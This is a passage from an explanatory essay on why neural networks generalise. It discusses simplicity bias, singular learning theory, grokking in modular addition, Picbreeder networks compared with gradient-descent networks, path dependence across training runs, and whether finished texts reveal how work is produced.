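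Mingard tested the idea on networks small enough to sample thoroughly. They take four bits and return one, which allows 65,536 functions, and their weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit checks for one combination of conditions, such as "the first bit is on and the third is off". The network outputs 1 if any of the chosen combinations occurs and 0 otherwise, or the reverse. The complexity of a function is the smallest number of conditions needed to express it.

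Mingard drew 100 million random settings of the weights. If all functions were equally likely, each would have turned up about 1,500 times. The two constant functions, which need no conditions, were by far the most common, and 631 functions never appeared. Simple functions generally took up much more of the weight space than complex ones, although some fairly simple functions were also rare.

Mingard also weakened this bias in ordinary networks by starting them with larger random weights, and those networks generalised poorly. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, so the complex functions together outweigh the simple ones unless the bias makes each function about 2^K times less likely. The result is fairly good evidence that the bias helps to cause generalisation, at least for functions of a few bits.

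### Fit, complexity and the logarithm of the data

Training differs from random sampling, so the argument still needs a reason why more space in the weights should matter when a network learns. Furman looks for one in singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators developed. It covers models in which some changes to the weights leave the output unchanged. Such changes are called degeneracies, and neural networks have many of them. For example, if a unit never activates, its outgoing weights can take any value.

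The mathematician Daniel Murfet explains the theory with sums of squares in Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Suppose a model has ten weights. Near one solution, the error grows as the sum of ten squares, so all ten weights have to be right. Near another, it grows as the sum of eight squares, and the other two weights can change freely. The learning coefficient, λ, is half the number of squares, so it is 5 for the first solution and 4 for the second, which is more degenerate. Networks also have solutions where the error has a more complicated shape and λ is harder to calculate.

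The coefficient describes how quickly data narrow down the weights. When D squares add up to less than ε, the D weights lie inside a ball of radius √ε, and its volume is proportional to ε^(D/2), or ε^λ. With n examples, the data can rule out weights whose average error is more than about 1/n above the minimum. The volume that survives is therefore proportional to n^(−λ). Taking minus its logarithm gives λ log n, and adding the total error on the data gives the free energy of a solution:

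F ≈ nL + λ log n.

Here L is the average error per example, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as data arrive. It gives the region around each solution a probability proportional to e^(−F), so the region with the lowest free energy F is the most probable.

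Suppose that the solution with λ = 5 has an average error 0.01 lower than the one with λ = 4. After 100 examples, its better fit adds 1 to its log odds, but its extra complexity subtracts log 100, or 4.6. The Bayesian learner therefore favours the more degenerate solution (λ = 4) by about 37 to one. After 1,000 examples, the better fit adds 10 and the extra complexity subtracts 6.9, so the learner favours the more accurate solution by about 22 to one. The preference switches at around 650 examples, if we ignore the smaller terms that the formula leaves out. When two solutions fit equally well, the learner always ends up favouring the more degenerate one, and more data only strengthen that preference.

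The same coefficient governs error on new data, which exceeds the lowest possible error by about λ/n. It is also related to description length. A two-part code describes a model first and then uses it to describe the data. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, 2025) proves that there is such a code whose excess length depends on the learning coefficient. A degenerate network therefore needs fewer bits to describe to the necessary precision.

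All this holds for a Bayesian learner, which considers every setting of the weights at once, whereas gradient descent follows a single path. Murfet told Filan that nobody has rigorously connected the two kinds of learning. Furman suggests that gradient descent tends to stay near degenerate solutions because the slope there is close to zero in many directions. He guesses there is a good chance that the Bayesian account provides 80 per cent of the explanation. Mingard found that training approximates Bayesian learning in very wide networks, but that the approximation fails when networks substantially change their internal representations during training. This is a serious limitation, because we would expect such changes when a network discovers a new method.

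### A network that adds on a circle

The most detailed evidence for the hypothesis comes from networks trained on arithmetic. In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that small networks trained on tables of arithmetic could suddenly begin to generalise long after memorising their examples. In the most closely studied version, the network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and has to give their sum modulo 113 (the remainder after division by 113), so 70 + 60 gives 17. The network trains on about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

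The network soon gets all the training pairs right but does no better than chance on the pairs it hasn't seen. If training continues, little seems to change for a long time, since the error on the training pairs is already close to zero. Then accuracy on the unseen pairs climbs from chance to nearly 100 per cent within a few thousand steps. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

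In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It places each number a on a circle, at the angle 2πka/113, and represents that angle by its cosine and sine. It does this for several whole numbers k, or frequencies. Later layers then combine the angles α and β of the two inputs with the identities

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

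This gives the angle of the sum. A sum of 113 or more wraps around the circle, so the network never has to calculate a remainder. Finally, the network scores each possible answer c by adding up cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over all the frequencies k. For the correct answer, the cosine is 1 at every frequency.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny, because the correct answer would score 1 and a wrong answer one step away on the circle would score 0.998. Several frequencies together separate the answers much better. With frequencies of 14, 35 and 52, for example, the correct answer scores 3, while the answer that is one too high scores 0.712 − 0.367 − 0.969, or −0.624. Nanda and colleagues found these operations in the weights and confirmed their role by removing parts of the network.

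A full table of answers would take about 87,000 bits, while a program for adding and taking the remainder takes only a line or two. Weight decay, rather than the training error, can explain why the network changed, since the memorised answers already fitted the training pairs. This common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights keeps pushing the network towards smaller weights after the error has almost disappeared. Later analysis showed that the change is more gradual than it looks. The circular method forms first, and accuracy jumps slightly later, as the memorised answers disappear from the weights. Researchers have since found that networks learn related methods for many other mathematical groups, such as the ways of rearranging a set of objects.

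This is about as clear a case as we could hope for of a network replacing memorisation with a method. It found the method from examples that contained only questions and answers. However, it has recovered the source process only in the weaker sense, since its answers match those of ordinary addition but its steps are different. It can also take only the 113 numbers it trained on as input, so the test pairs are new combinations of familiar numbers and none are out of distribution. Furman admits that it is unclear how far the explanation by weight decay extends beyond this task.

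Most networks are much harder to read. Furman compares researchers who study them to neuroscientists trying to understand a games console by measuring single transistors. The neuroscientists would find a mess, even though the console runs programs. The comparison is fair, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a failure to find a program can always be blamed on poor tools. Separately trained networks often develop similar internal representations, which Furman counts as indirect support for the hypothesis.

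It is also hard to say what a network's program is. Furman distinguishes the weights, the "effective program" they carry out and the function that this program computes. One commenter on his essay objected that only the function matters for generalisation, because a complete table of sums and the circular method give the same answers. Furman replied that gradient descent acts on the weights, so two networks with identical answers can respond differently to further training. But because programs don't change smoothly as weights do, nobody can say where between two networks one program becomes another. Furman accepts that his hypothesis needs a mathematical definition of a space of programs, which doesn't exist yet.

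### Short programs that take too long

A forward pass, one run of a network from input to output, has a fixed number of steps. Solomonoff induction, however, gives a short program its full weight no matter how long the program takes to run. A Solomonoff learner that saw enough of Rule 30's centre column would therefore predict the rest. No known method allows a network with a fixed number of layers to do this.

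A commenter raised a related objection. Furman describes programs as circuits made of simple parts, but a single circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so it can't do everything a general-purpose computer can. Furman agreed but replied that a family of circuits can, if one rule generates a circuit for every size. Training, however, produces a single network rather than such a family.

The hypothesis should therefore be limited to programs that are both short and fast, and Furman does refer to functions that can be computed efficiently. This class is still large. Mathematicians have constructed functions that deep networks can represent with a modest number of weights, while shallow networks would need exponentially many. A language model also runs once for every word or part of a word it writes, so it can spread a long calculation over many forward passes by writing out the intermediate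 steps.

Gradient descent can fail to find even a fast program. Pseudorandom functions, for example, are short, fast programs whose outputs no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. An engineer could write one directly into the weights of a large network, so a Bayesian learner would find it from fairly few examples. But if gradient descent could find it in a reasonable time, it would break the cryptography that relies on such functions. Furman himself uses this example to show that gradient descent and Solomonoff induction must differ.

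### Simple for a program, hard for a network

Parity is a more familiar example. The parity of a row of bits is 1 if the row has an odd number of 1s, and a program can calculate it by flipping a single stored bit each time it reads a 1. In Mingard's small networks, however, expressing the parity of k bits takes k × 2^(k−1) conditions, which is 4 for two bits and 448 for seven.

Mingard tried to teach parity to networks with seven inputs, using up to 96 of the 128 possible rows as examples. Without weight decay, the networks eventually learned the parity of up to four bits, but for six or seven they never did better than chance on the remaining rows. For seven bits, more examples even made their predictions worse. This is probably because changing any one bit reverses the parity, so each example pushes a network that tends to give similar rows similar answers toward wrong predictions. Weight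 decay helped with the easier cases. For four bits, it led to the shortest possible solution, with eight combinations of conditions. Because the weights could take only three values, Mingard trained these networks mainly by a form of random search, although a method closer to gradient descent gave similar results.

Ordinary networks trained by gradient descent can learn the parity of k particular bits among n, but they need about n^k steps. When n is a hundred, that is a million steps for three bits and 10²⁰ for ten. Yet the problem is easy to solve as a system of linear equations. Each example gives one equation about which of the hundred bits count, so slightly more than a hundred examples are usually enough to identify them.

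For this reason, Dmitry objects in his discussion with Lucius and Kaarel that networks find the simplest solution that is a small change from what they already have, rather than the simplest solution overall. Training must therefore be able to make steady progress all the way from the random starting weights to the final solution. Lucius agrees, and calls his own argument a first approximation. Furman also accepts that what a network learns early can affect what it learns later, which never happens to an ideal Bayesian learner. This is a large concession, because it means that the data and a preference for simplicity don't fully determine the result, and that we also need to know which solutions training can reach.

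### Exact solutions that training abandons

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started training at the right answer, which avoided the question of whether training could reach it. They used six artificial languages. One consists of a number of a's followed by the same number of b's, and another adds the same number of c's. Two consist of correctly nested brackets, one with a single kind of bracket and the other with two kinds. The last two are nested additions such as ((1+1)+1) and a tiny fragment of English, with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". For each language, they obtained a small network that predicts the next symbol with exactly or almost exactly the right probabilities, then trained it further to see whether it would stay correct.

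They compared the usual training objectives with one based on description length. The usual objectives measure the error alone, or add a penalty on the absolute values of the weights (L1) or on their squares (L2, which corresponds to weight decay). The alternative minimises |H| + |D:H|, where |H| is the number of bits needed to write down the network and |D:H| is the number needed to write down the data given the network. They wrote each weight as a fraction, so a weight of 1/10 takes few bits, while 0.02234, which is 1117/50,000, takes many.

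Gradient descent can't minimise |H|, which changes in jumps, so the team mostly used a genetic algorithm that mutates networks and keeps the better ones. With the description-length objective, the error on test strings was never more than 2 per cent above the best possible. The objective also shortened some of the networks, including the one for English, which shrank from 870 bits to 414. On the English fragment, the error was 12.6 per cent above the best possible with L1, 21 per cent with L2 and 39.4 per cent with no penalty. When the algorithm could change a network's weights but not its structure, the pattern was similar for the harder languages, but the differences were very small for the two simplest.

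The team tried gradient descent on the three languages for which they had suitable networks. The table gives the error on test strings as a percentage above the best possible value.

| Language | Before training | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then as many b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| a's, b's and c's in equal numbers | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| One kind of bracket | 0.8 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 |

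Every objective made every network worse. Abudy and colleagues conclude that the exact solutions aren't local minima of the usual objectives, so the objectives are at fault. They argue that if training moves a network away from the right program when it starts there, we shouldn't expect training to find that program from random weights.

Defenders of the hypothesis can reasonably reply that it is about gradient descent, while the large errors came from the genetic algorithm. Without a penalty, gradient descent raised the error by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. Some drift is unavoidable, because a sample of 500 strings never matches the true probabilities exactly. For a model with ten weights and no degeneracy, the λ/n rule predicts an excess of about 0.5 per cent on the first language, which is more than the networks showed. The larger errors under L1 and L2 probably arose because the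 penalties were too strong, not because the networks had begun to memorise, since the networks for the first and third languages usually fitted the training strings less well than before. The team reports only one penalty strength for gradient descent. The networks were also tiny, with around ten units, so they had few spare weights to give simple solutions the advantage in volume that Furman's argument relies on.

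Despite this reply, small weights and short descriptions are still different things. One of the exact networks for a's and b's contains weights of 15 and −15. Each is quick to write down but adds 225 to a penalty on squared weights, while 0.02234 takes longer to write down and adds almost nothing. In modular addition, the general method needed smaller weights than the memorised table, so weight decay pushed the network towards it. For counting, the same penalty pushed networks away from an exact solution. Whether weight decay favours the source process therefore depends on the task. Abudy and colleagues expect that a penalty on description length would also help transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, but they hadn't tested this.

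## The case that a network's training path decides what it becomes

Gradient descent can only make small changes to what a network already has, so two networks might give the same answers but produce them in different ways. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares a network that people bred over many generations with one that gradient descent trained to draw the same picture, and finds that the two respond very differently when a single weight changes. The October 2026 version corrects some wording and credits an earlier thesis with one of the methods, but has the same experiments and conclusions as the May 2025 original.

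### Pictures bred without a target

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture was drawn by a small network. For each pixel, the network took the x and y coordinates and the distance from the centre, and returned a colour. The site showed each visitor 15 pictures, the visitor chose one or more as parents, and the program mutated the parents' networks to make the next generation. Visitors could also publish a picture for others to breed from.

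Nobody set a target, so if an egg began to look like a teapot, the visitor could start breeding teapots. Most networks of this kind draw shapeless blobs, but visitors found thousands of interesting pictures, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

The networks started small. The breeding algorithm, called NEAT, changes weights and occasionally adds a unit or a connection, so later pictures build on units from earlier ones. Different units can apply different functions. A sine produces a pattern that repeats across the picture, while the bell-shaped function 2e^(−x²) − 1 produces a symmetrical one, because it has the same value (about 0.56) at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. If later units receive the horizontal position only through this bell-shaped function, their outputs are left-right symmetrical whatever their weights are.

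Kumar and colleagues then tried to reproduce the skull by gradient descent. Training got stuck on the original, irregular wiring in all three attempts, so they rewrote the network in regular layers without changing its computation. They replaced its weights with random ones and trained it on all 65,536 pixels of the skull for 100,000 steps. The resulting image looks identical to the original. The layered network can represent the bred solution exactly, so a lack of capacity can't explain why training found a different one.

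### What happens when one weight changes

The only inputs are positions, so each hidden unit's activity across all inputs also forms a picture. In the bred network, these pictures become symmetrical in the early layers and mostly stay that way. Different units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The whole network contains only 24 distinct patterns, and its other units carry copies forward. The trained network contains far more patterns, many with fine, irregular detail that looks nothing like a skull. The left and right sides of its pictures match only in the output, after 12 layers without symmetry.

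Kumar and colleagues call the bred network's organisation a unified factored representation. "Unified" means the network encodes each regularity once and reuses it, and "factored" means it can vary independent features separately. They call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It encodes the same regularity in several disconnected places, and changing one feature disturbs others.

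To test the difference, the team varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. Changing one weight in the bred network made the mouth taller or shorter. Changing another made the skull wink, which broke the symmetry but left the rest of the face intact. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted the skull and destroyed its symmetry. The butterfly and the apple gave similar results. One weight in the bred apple's network swung the stem from side to side, while a weight that changed the size of the trained apple also altered its stem.

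A much simpler picture shows why this could matter. Suppose it has one grey square on each side, both with a brightness of 0.5. One network stores a single number and uses it for both squares, while another stores a separate number for each. Both networks produce the same picture. If they are trained further on a brighter left square, with no data for the right one, the first network brightens both squares and the second brightens only the left. The first network's change to the right square is correct if the two squares should always match.

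The units of the trained network might look disorganised only because its meaningful features are spread over combinations of units. Kumar and colleagues tested this by plotting the main combinations and changing weights in random directions. The trained network looked slightly more orderly in the plots, but the weight changes still distorted the skull. Networks with a more standard operation in every unit were also disorganised. However, the evidence is visual, and the team gives no numerical measure of how fractured a network is.

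The result counts against the view that training finds short programs. A program that drew one side of the skull and mirrored it, with a few corrections, would be shorter than one that drew both sides separately, and gradient descent didn't find it. But the listed training settings don't include weight decay, which helped networks replace memorised sums with a general method. A short program also wouldn't necessarily have separate controls. If the mouth never moves in the data, the shortest program for the skull doesn't need a weight that opens the mouth.

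### Whether the order of discoveries explains the difference

Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the order in which the features appeared. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical between the 20th and 36th steps of its history and later acquired something like a face, long before anyone saw a skull. Each new feature built on those already there. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture, with no stage at which symmetry came first.

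But the experiment changed several things at once. The bred network grew from a small one, people chose its ancestors, no one had a target, and NEAT made the changes. Woolley and Stanley had earlier separated some of these factors in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, using NEAT to evolve networks towards Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, without people choosing along the way. According to Kumar and colleagues, the resulting networks had significantly more units and connections than the originals. NEAT alone is therefore not enough to produce compact networks, and a fixed target seems to be part of the problem.

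Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human visitors with AI agents that could interpret pictures and also had no target. A skull that the agents evolved changed more smoothly than the one trained by gradient descent, but its features were less cleanly separated than those of the human-bred skull. The agents also kept returning to similar pictures and made smaller conceptual leaps than people did. This suggests that breeding without a target helps even when no people are involved, although the evidence is only one more skull.

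The bred skull's good behaviour may come partly from selection for useful mutations, and not only from the order of its ancestors. Picbreeder's visitors always chose among mutated networks, so a network whose mutations gave attractive pictures was more likely to have descendants. Breeding therefore tested how networks responded to changes in their weights, whereas gradient descent was scored only on the unaltered skull. Kumar and colleagues measured this same response to weight changes. Similarly, training the artificial lizard's rule on damaged patterns made the lizard repair itself much more reliably.

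A more direct test would use gradient descent to train one network on the skull's ancestors in their original order and another on the same pictures in a different order. Kumar and colleagues don't report such a test.

### From one skull to large models

Kumar and colleagues think large language models may have similar defects. In their analogy, each pixel position is a question and its colour is the answer, so the whole skull stands for everything a language model can do. A model could then answer every test question correctly and still be fractured inside. They expect the damage to appear when examples are scarce and when a model has to create something new or keep learning.

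They also suggest how fractures might arise. People learn arithmetic before calculus, but a language model encounters both throughout its training. The model needs some arithmetic for calculus before it has a good general method, so training may produce a separate, makeshift method for calculus. Once both methods work, little error is left to push the network to merge them.

The evidence from large models is much weaker than the evidence from the skull. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but each time it gave ten as the total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. An image generator that OpenAI released in 2025 could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. We would expect such failures if the models used separate methods for similar tasks, but they could also have other causes, such as too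 few pictures of apes' hands in the training data. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake with the animals.

Kumar and colleagues reply that better answers don't prove that a network's internal fractures are gone, since the network trained to draw the skull produces a perfect image despite its fractures. This is true, but it makes their hypothesis hard to test from answers alone. If they count inconsistent answers as evidence of fractures, they also need some other measurement that could count as evidence against fractures.

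The skull experiment also doesn't test the network on new cases. Training covered every pixel, so the network could reach zero error without needing a rule about skulls. A shared mechanism for symmetry would be much more useful if the network had to learn thousands of different skulls. Kumar and colleagues propose training on two, four, eight and eventually many more skulls, and accept that the network might reorganise itself at some point, as networks that learn modular addition do. They doubt that this would solve the problem at the frontiers of knowledge, where there are always few examples.

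Biology only partly supports Kumar and colleagues' ideal. They point out that an animal's DNA largely encodes the two sides of the body once, which is a unified representation. But genes often affect several traits, and one that makes cats white can also make them deaf. Evolution had no target either, yet it produced bodies whose genetic controls are partly entangled. A network may therefore not need fully separate controls to be adaptable, and Kumar and colleagues say that complete separation is an ideal that may be unattainable.

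### Runs that differ only by chance

Picbreeder shows that two very different kinds of search can lead to different networks. Researchers test how much ordinary training depends on its path by repeating it with the same data and settings but a different random seed. The seed is a number that determines the program's random choices, which usually include the starting weights and the order of the examples.

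In 2020, McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies began with the same pretrained model and differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. They all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on ordinary test sentences. But when they had to recognise that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. The same year, Dodge and colleagues varied starting weights and data order separately and found that each contributed about equally to differences in BERT's performance. The order of training examples therefore affects the result on its own, as strict path dependence requires.

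Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, investigated which data make outcomes unpredictable. They trained small language models to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes a question when "does" moves to the front. A model could learn either of two rules that fit this example. The linear rule is to move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence. The correct rule in English is to move the auxiliary of the main clause, which requires something like a tree of clauses.

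Both rules give the right answer for every question in the training data. They differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", because the first auxiliary is inside the clause "who doesn't sing". The tree rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule gives an ungrammatical question. A model's accuracy on such out-of-distribution sentences shows which rule it has learned, with 100 per cent indicating the tree rule and 0 the linear rule.

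The models also had to copy some statements unchanged, and these statements determined which rule the models learned. In one version of the data, every copied statement had a clause between the subject and its verb (centre embedding), as in the sentence about the unicorn that doesn't sing. In another version, extra clauses came only at the end, and a third had no copying at all. Qin and colleagues trained 50 models with different seeds on each version. Most of the models trained with centre embedding learned the tree rule and none of the others did, although the questions were the same in all three versions. A plausible reason is that predicting the verb in a centre-embedded sentence requires keeping track of a subject several words back, and the tree rule for questions can use the same information.

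A second task, changing verbs from the past tense to the present, gave similar results. When "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" is put into the present tense, the verb has to agree with "zebra", not the nearer "peacocks". When 5 per cent of the training sentences had centre embedding, most models did worse than chance on unfamiliar sentences of this type. As the proportion rose to 50 per cent, most learned to find the real subject.

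### When the data leave two rules open

Mixing the two kinds of copied statement made the runs diverge from one another. Every model still got all the familiar questions right, but accuracy on the unfamiliar ones could swing widely during training. Qin and colleagues measured these swings by testing each model every 2,000 steps and averaging the absolute change in accuracy from one test to the next. A model that alternated between 20 and 80 per cent would score 0.6, while one that stayed at either value would score 0.

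The models with stable training all ended near 0 or 100 per cent. Even when only a tenth of the copied statements favoured the linear rule, some stable runs ended with one rule and some with the other. Models with unstable training ended in between. Because the stable runs ended in only two places, they are more like balls in Waddington's branching valleys than like Pólya's urn.

The variety of sentence structures also mattered. Qin and colleagues kept the number of copied statements at 50,000, all with centre embedding, and varied the number of different clause structures among them. With fewer than five structures, training was stable, but the models applied the tree rule only to structures they had seen. With five to 20, training was often unstable. With at least 50, the models reliably learned the general tree rule. Chance therefore has little influence when the data give clear and varied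 evidence for one rule, and much more when the evidence is mixed or only moderately varied. These were small models with a vocabulary of 72 words, however, and Qin and colleagues warn that larger ones may behave differently.

Different seeds can give different results even when the path doesn't matter. Suppose a Bayesian learner draws one solution at random in proportion to its probability, with no training path involved. If the first of two solutions has a free energy lower by 1, the odds are e to one in its favor, so in 50 independent draws we would expect about 37 of the first and 13 of the second. The stable runs are better evidence of path dependence because they keep their rule for the rest of training, while the unstable runs repeatedly lose the effects of earlier training.

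### Why learning comes in stages

Training often proceeds in stages, with the error barely changing for a long time and then dropping sharply. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain these plateaus by showing how a large network can behave like a small one. If two hidden units have the same incoming and outgoing weights, they receive the same corrections at every step, so they stay identical and act as one unit.

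The best solution for a smaller network is usually a saddle point for the larger one. The slope there is zero, but moving away in some directions lowers the error. Training slows near the saddle until a small difference between the units has grown enough to matter. The larger network then gains another effective unit, and the error drops until the network nears the next saddle. The bias towards simple functions therefore appears in the order of learning, with solutions that need few units coming first.

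Zhang and colleagues identify two reasons why some weights grow before others. In linear networks, whose units only add and multiply by weights, the reason lies in the data. Suppose a network has to learn two independent patterns, and the first is three times as strong in the data as the second. While the weights are tiny, those for the first pattern grow as e^(3t) and those for the second as e^t. If both start at 0.001, the weights for the second pattern are only at 0.01 when those for the first reach 1. They take three times as long to reach 1, and the error stays on a plateau for most of the extra time.

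In a simplified version of attention, the mechanism that language models use to relate words to one another, training turns small differences between the random starting weights into large ones, because a unit's growth rate rises steeply with its size. In the simplest case, a weight v grows at a rate of v², so v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t). If two weights start at 0.010 and 0.009, the first is about 11 per cent larger. At t = 99 the first has reached 1 and the second only 0.083, so the first is about twelve times as large.

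In the linear case, the data fix the order of the stages, so every run that starts from small enough weights learns the strong pattern first. In the attention case, chance determines which unit grows first, but the units are interchangeable, so swapping them doesn't change what the network computes.

Staged learning isn't universal. The plateaus are shorter when the starting weights are larger or the patterns are more equal in strength. Zhang and colleagues proved their results on growth only for certain two-layer networks, though many deeper networks showed similar stages in simulations. In the skull experiment, the error fell without obvious plateaus. The later features of the Picbreeder skull reused earlier ones, but training in stages doesn't guarantee that a network's later units will reuse what its earlier units have learned.

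### Units that join late

Some methods add units during training, which lets researchers see what happens to units added late. In *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity*, Lillo and Cheney (2026) trained networks to recognise 100 kinds of object in small photographs. In one group, they switched on only 5 per cent of the units in the adjustable layers at first and gradually added more. In another, they started with all the units and gradually removed some.

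The new units were about as active as the old ones from the start but received much weaker gradients, a condition Lillo and Cheney call "forward-active yet backward-starved". Their high activity was partly due to the selection method, which favoured units that would often be active. But the gradients were still weak when the team selected units by their gradients, and adding units more frequently made the problem worse.

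Existing structure in a network can hinder later structure even when the two don't compete directly. The correction to a unit's incoming weights is proportional to the remaining error multiplied by the unit's outgoing weights. If an old unit has an outgoing weight of 1 and a new one has an outgoing weight of 0.01, the new unit's incoming weights receive a correction one hundredth as large, even if both units are equally active. The old units may also have already removed most of the error that the new one could have helped reduce.

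It is less clear how much this harms the final network. In their summary, Lillo and Cheney describe the growing networks as weaker during training, but in their main comparison these networks finished with 54.3 per cent accuracy, against 50.2 per cent for those that lost units. When they kept each network's final selection of units, reset the weights and trained again, the two groups performed equally well. In small networks that recognised handwritten digits, the two groups did not differ consistently even before the reset.

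### Evidence that separate runs converge

Similarities between separately trained networks may be evidence against a strong effect of the training path on internal representations. In 2024, Huh and colleagues compared networks by checking whether they treated the same items as similar. They found that better-performing image networks resembled one another more, and that better language models were more similar to image networks. They suggested that capable networks are converging on a shared representation of the world. But the overlap between language and image networks reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves room for large differences.

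Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, offer a reason for convergence that doesn't require a common path. They studied two-layer linear networks, in which many settings of the weights compute the same function, some with almost arbitrary internal representations. The choice of settings narrows if the network must also withstand random noise in its weights.

In the model with two weights u and v, whose product has to be 2, adding independent noise with variance s² to each weight gives the output a variance of approximately s²(u² + v²). This is 4s² when u = v = √2, and about 400s², a hundred times as much, when u = 0.1 and v = 20. The setting least affected by noise also has the smallest sum of squared weights, so weight decay favours it too.

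In larger linear networks, Braun and colleagues found that all the solutions with the smallest weights have the same pattern of similarities between inputs, although individual units can behave differently. Neither good performance on new data nor resistance to noise in the inputs forced networks to share this pattern. They also found that networks with different functions can appear similar, so a high similarity score is weak evidence that two networks work in the same way. The result also fits Picbreeder, where repeated mutation would favour networks that tolerate changes in their weights.

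A related argument comes from physics. When silver nitrate and table salt mix in water, tiny clusters of silver chloride form and dissolve until some are large enough to survive. These grow quickly, and then the solid slowly rearranges itself. Many other physical systems go through the same stages because they all move downhill on an uneven landscape while random noise disturbs them. Physicists call it universality when systems that differ in their details share the same large-scale behaviour for such general reasons. Gradient descent on random batches of examples also moves downhill with noise. Weak detectors for patterns in the data appear early, the useful ones grow, and weight decay may later remove the rest.

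The comparison with crystal growth gives a reason to expect most training runs to go through the same stages, though their results may differ. Chance largely determines where the first clusters survive, and the crystals that grow around them are hard to undo. If networks behave similarly, early accidents could determine the details of the trained network. How closely training follows the physical theory remains uncertain.

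### Finding networks by guessing

Random search removes the training path. In 2023, Chiang and colleagues drew random weights for small image networks until one classified all its training pictures correctly. Networks found this way did about as well on new pictures as networks trained by gradient descent to a comparable fit. Mingard's experiments with random weights suggest the same. Gradient descent therefore can't be the only source of generalisation, much of which comes from the network's design.

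Guessing works only with very small sets of examples. A network that gave random answers would sort 20 pictures into two kinds correctly about once in a million tries, and 40 pictures about once in a trillion. The bias towards simple functions improves these odds, but nobody could find a large language model this way. The experiments measured accuracy on new pictures of a familiar kind, so they don't show whether the guessed networks would share representations with trained ones or respond the same way to further training.

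### Which properties depend on the path

Accuracy on familiar kinds of data depends very little on the training path, at least when training succeeds. The order in which a network learns simple and complex patterns is also fairly predictable, because it depends mostly on the data and the network's design. Which unit does which job depends on chance, but this usually doesn't affect the network's answers.

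Out-of-distribution behaviour, by contrast, can vary greatly between runs when more than one rule fits the training data, as was the case for BERT and the question-forming models. More varied data, or data that favour one rule more clearly, can remove much of this variation.

A network's training path can affect its internal representations even when it doesn't affect its behaviour. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute several features of their inputs. The networks tended to represent the features they learned first more strongly, even when they eventually learned all the features equally well. They also tended to represent simpler features more strongly, so a strongly represented feature isn't necessarily more important to the network's task.

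How a network responds to further training probably also depends on its training path, because the response depends on the network's weights and not only on its outputs. The two skulls are the clearest example, but they came from very different kinds of search. We still don't know whether two ordinary training runs of a large model would differ nearly as much.

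## The case that finished work does not reveal how it was made

The skull bred on Picbreeder and the skull drawn by the trained network look identical, so nobody could tell from the pictures how each was made. The same may be true of text, since a published proof or novel leaves out most of the thinking behind it. Several writers argue that a language model trained on such texts learns what good work looks like without learning how people produce it.

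### Books without drafts

The software engineer Steve Newman gives a simple version of this view in *Process vs. Product* (2023). A language model learns by predicting the next word of existing texts. Its training data probably includes the Sherlock Holmes stories, but it doesn't show how Arthur Conan Doyle devised the plots. The data includes working computer code but little of the debugging. People writing a textbook often do something other than add the next word. An author may notice that a concept depends on one from a later chapter, go back to the outline, move a section and then change an earlier example to match, but the printed book doesn't show these steps.

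The equation 3523 × 5573 = 19,633,679 is a small example of finished work. Schoolchildren learn to reach the answer by long multiplication, adding four partial products (10,569, 246,610, 1,761,500 and 17,615,000) that don't appear in the equation. GPT-4, the leading language model when Newman was writing, got the answer wrong all ten times he tried it.

Newman considered two ways to supply the missing steps. One is to record people at work. Google researchers had trained a model on the sequence of edits that programmers made, and it wrote a program much as a programmer would, starting with a skeleton and adding functions one by one. But if a programmer stopped to think for five minutes, the record contained only a pause. The other is trial and error. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves and then improved by playing against itself, using wins to identify good moves.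 Newman doubted that this would extend easily to novels, because nobody knows how to score a million of them.

Newman also listed ways he might be wrong. One was that language models would learn to talk themselves through complex tasks step by step, which he thought unlikely without separate training for each kind of task. Something close to this has happened since 2024, as AI companies have trained "reasoning models" by having them write long chains of reasoning about problems with checkable answers, then reinforcing the chains that reach correct answers. He was right that models would need more than finished text, but the extra training also helped with many tasks it hadn't directly covered.

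### False starts that nobody writes down

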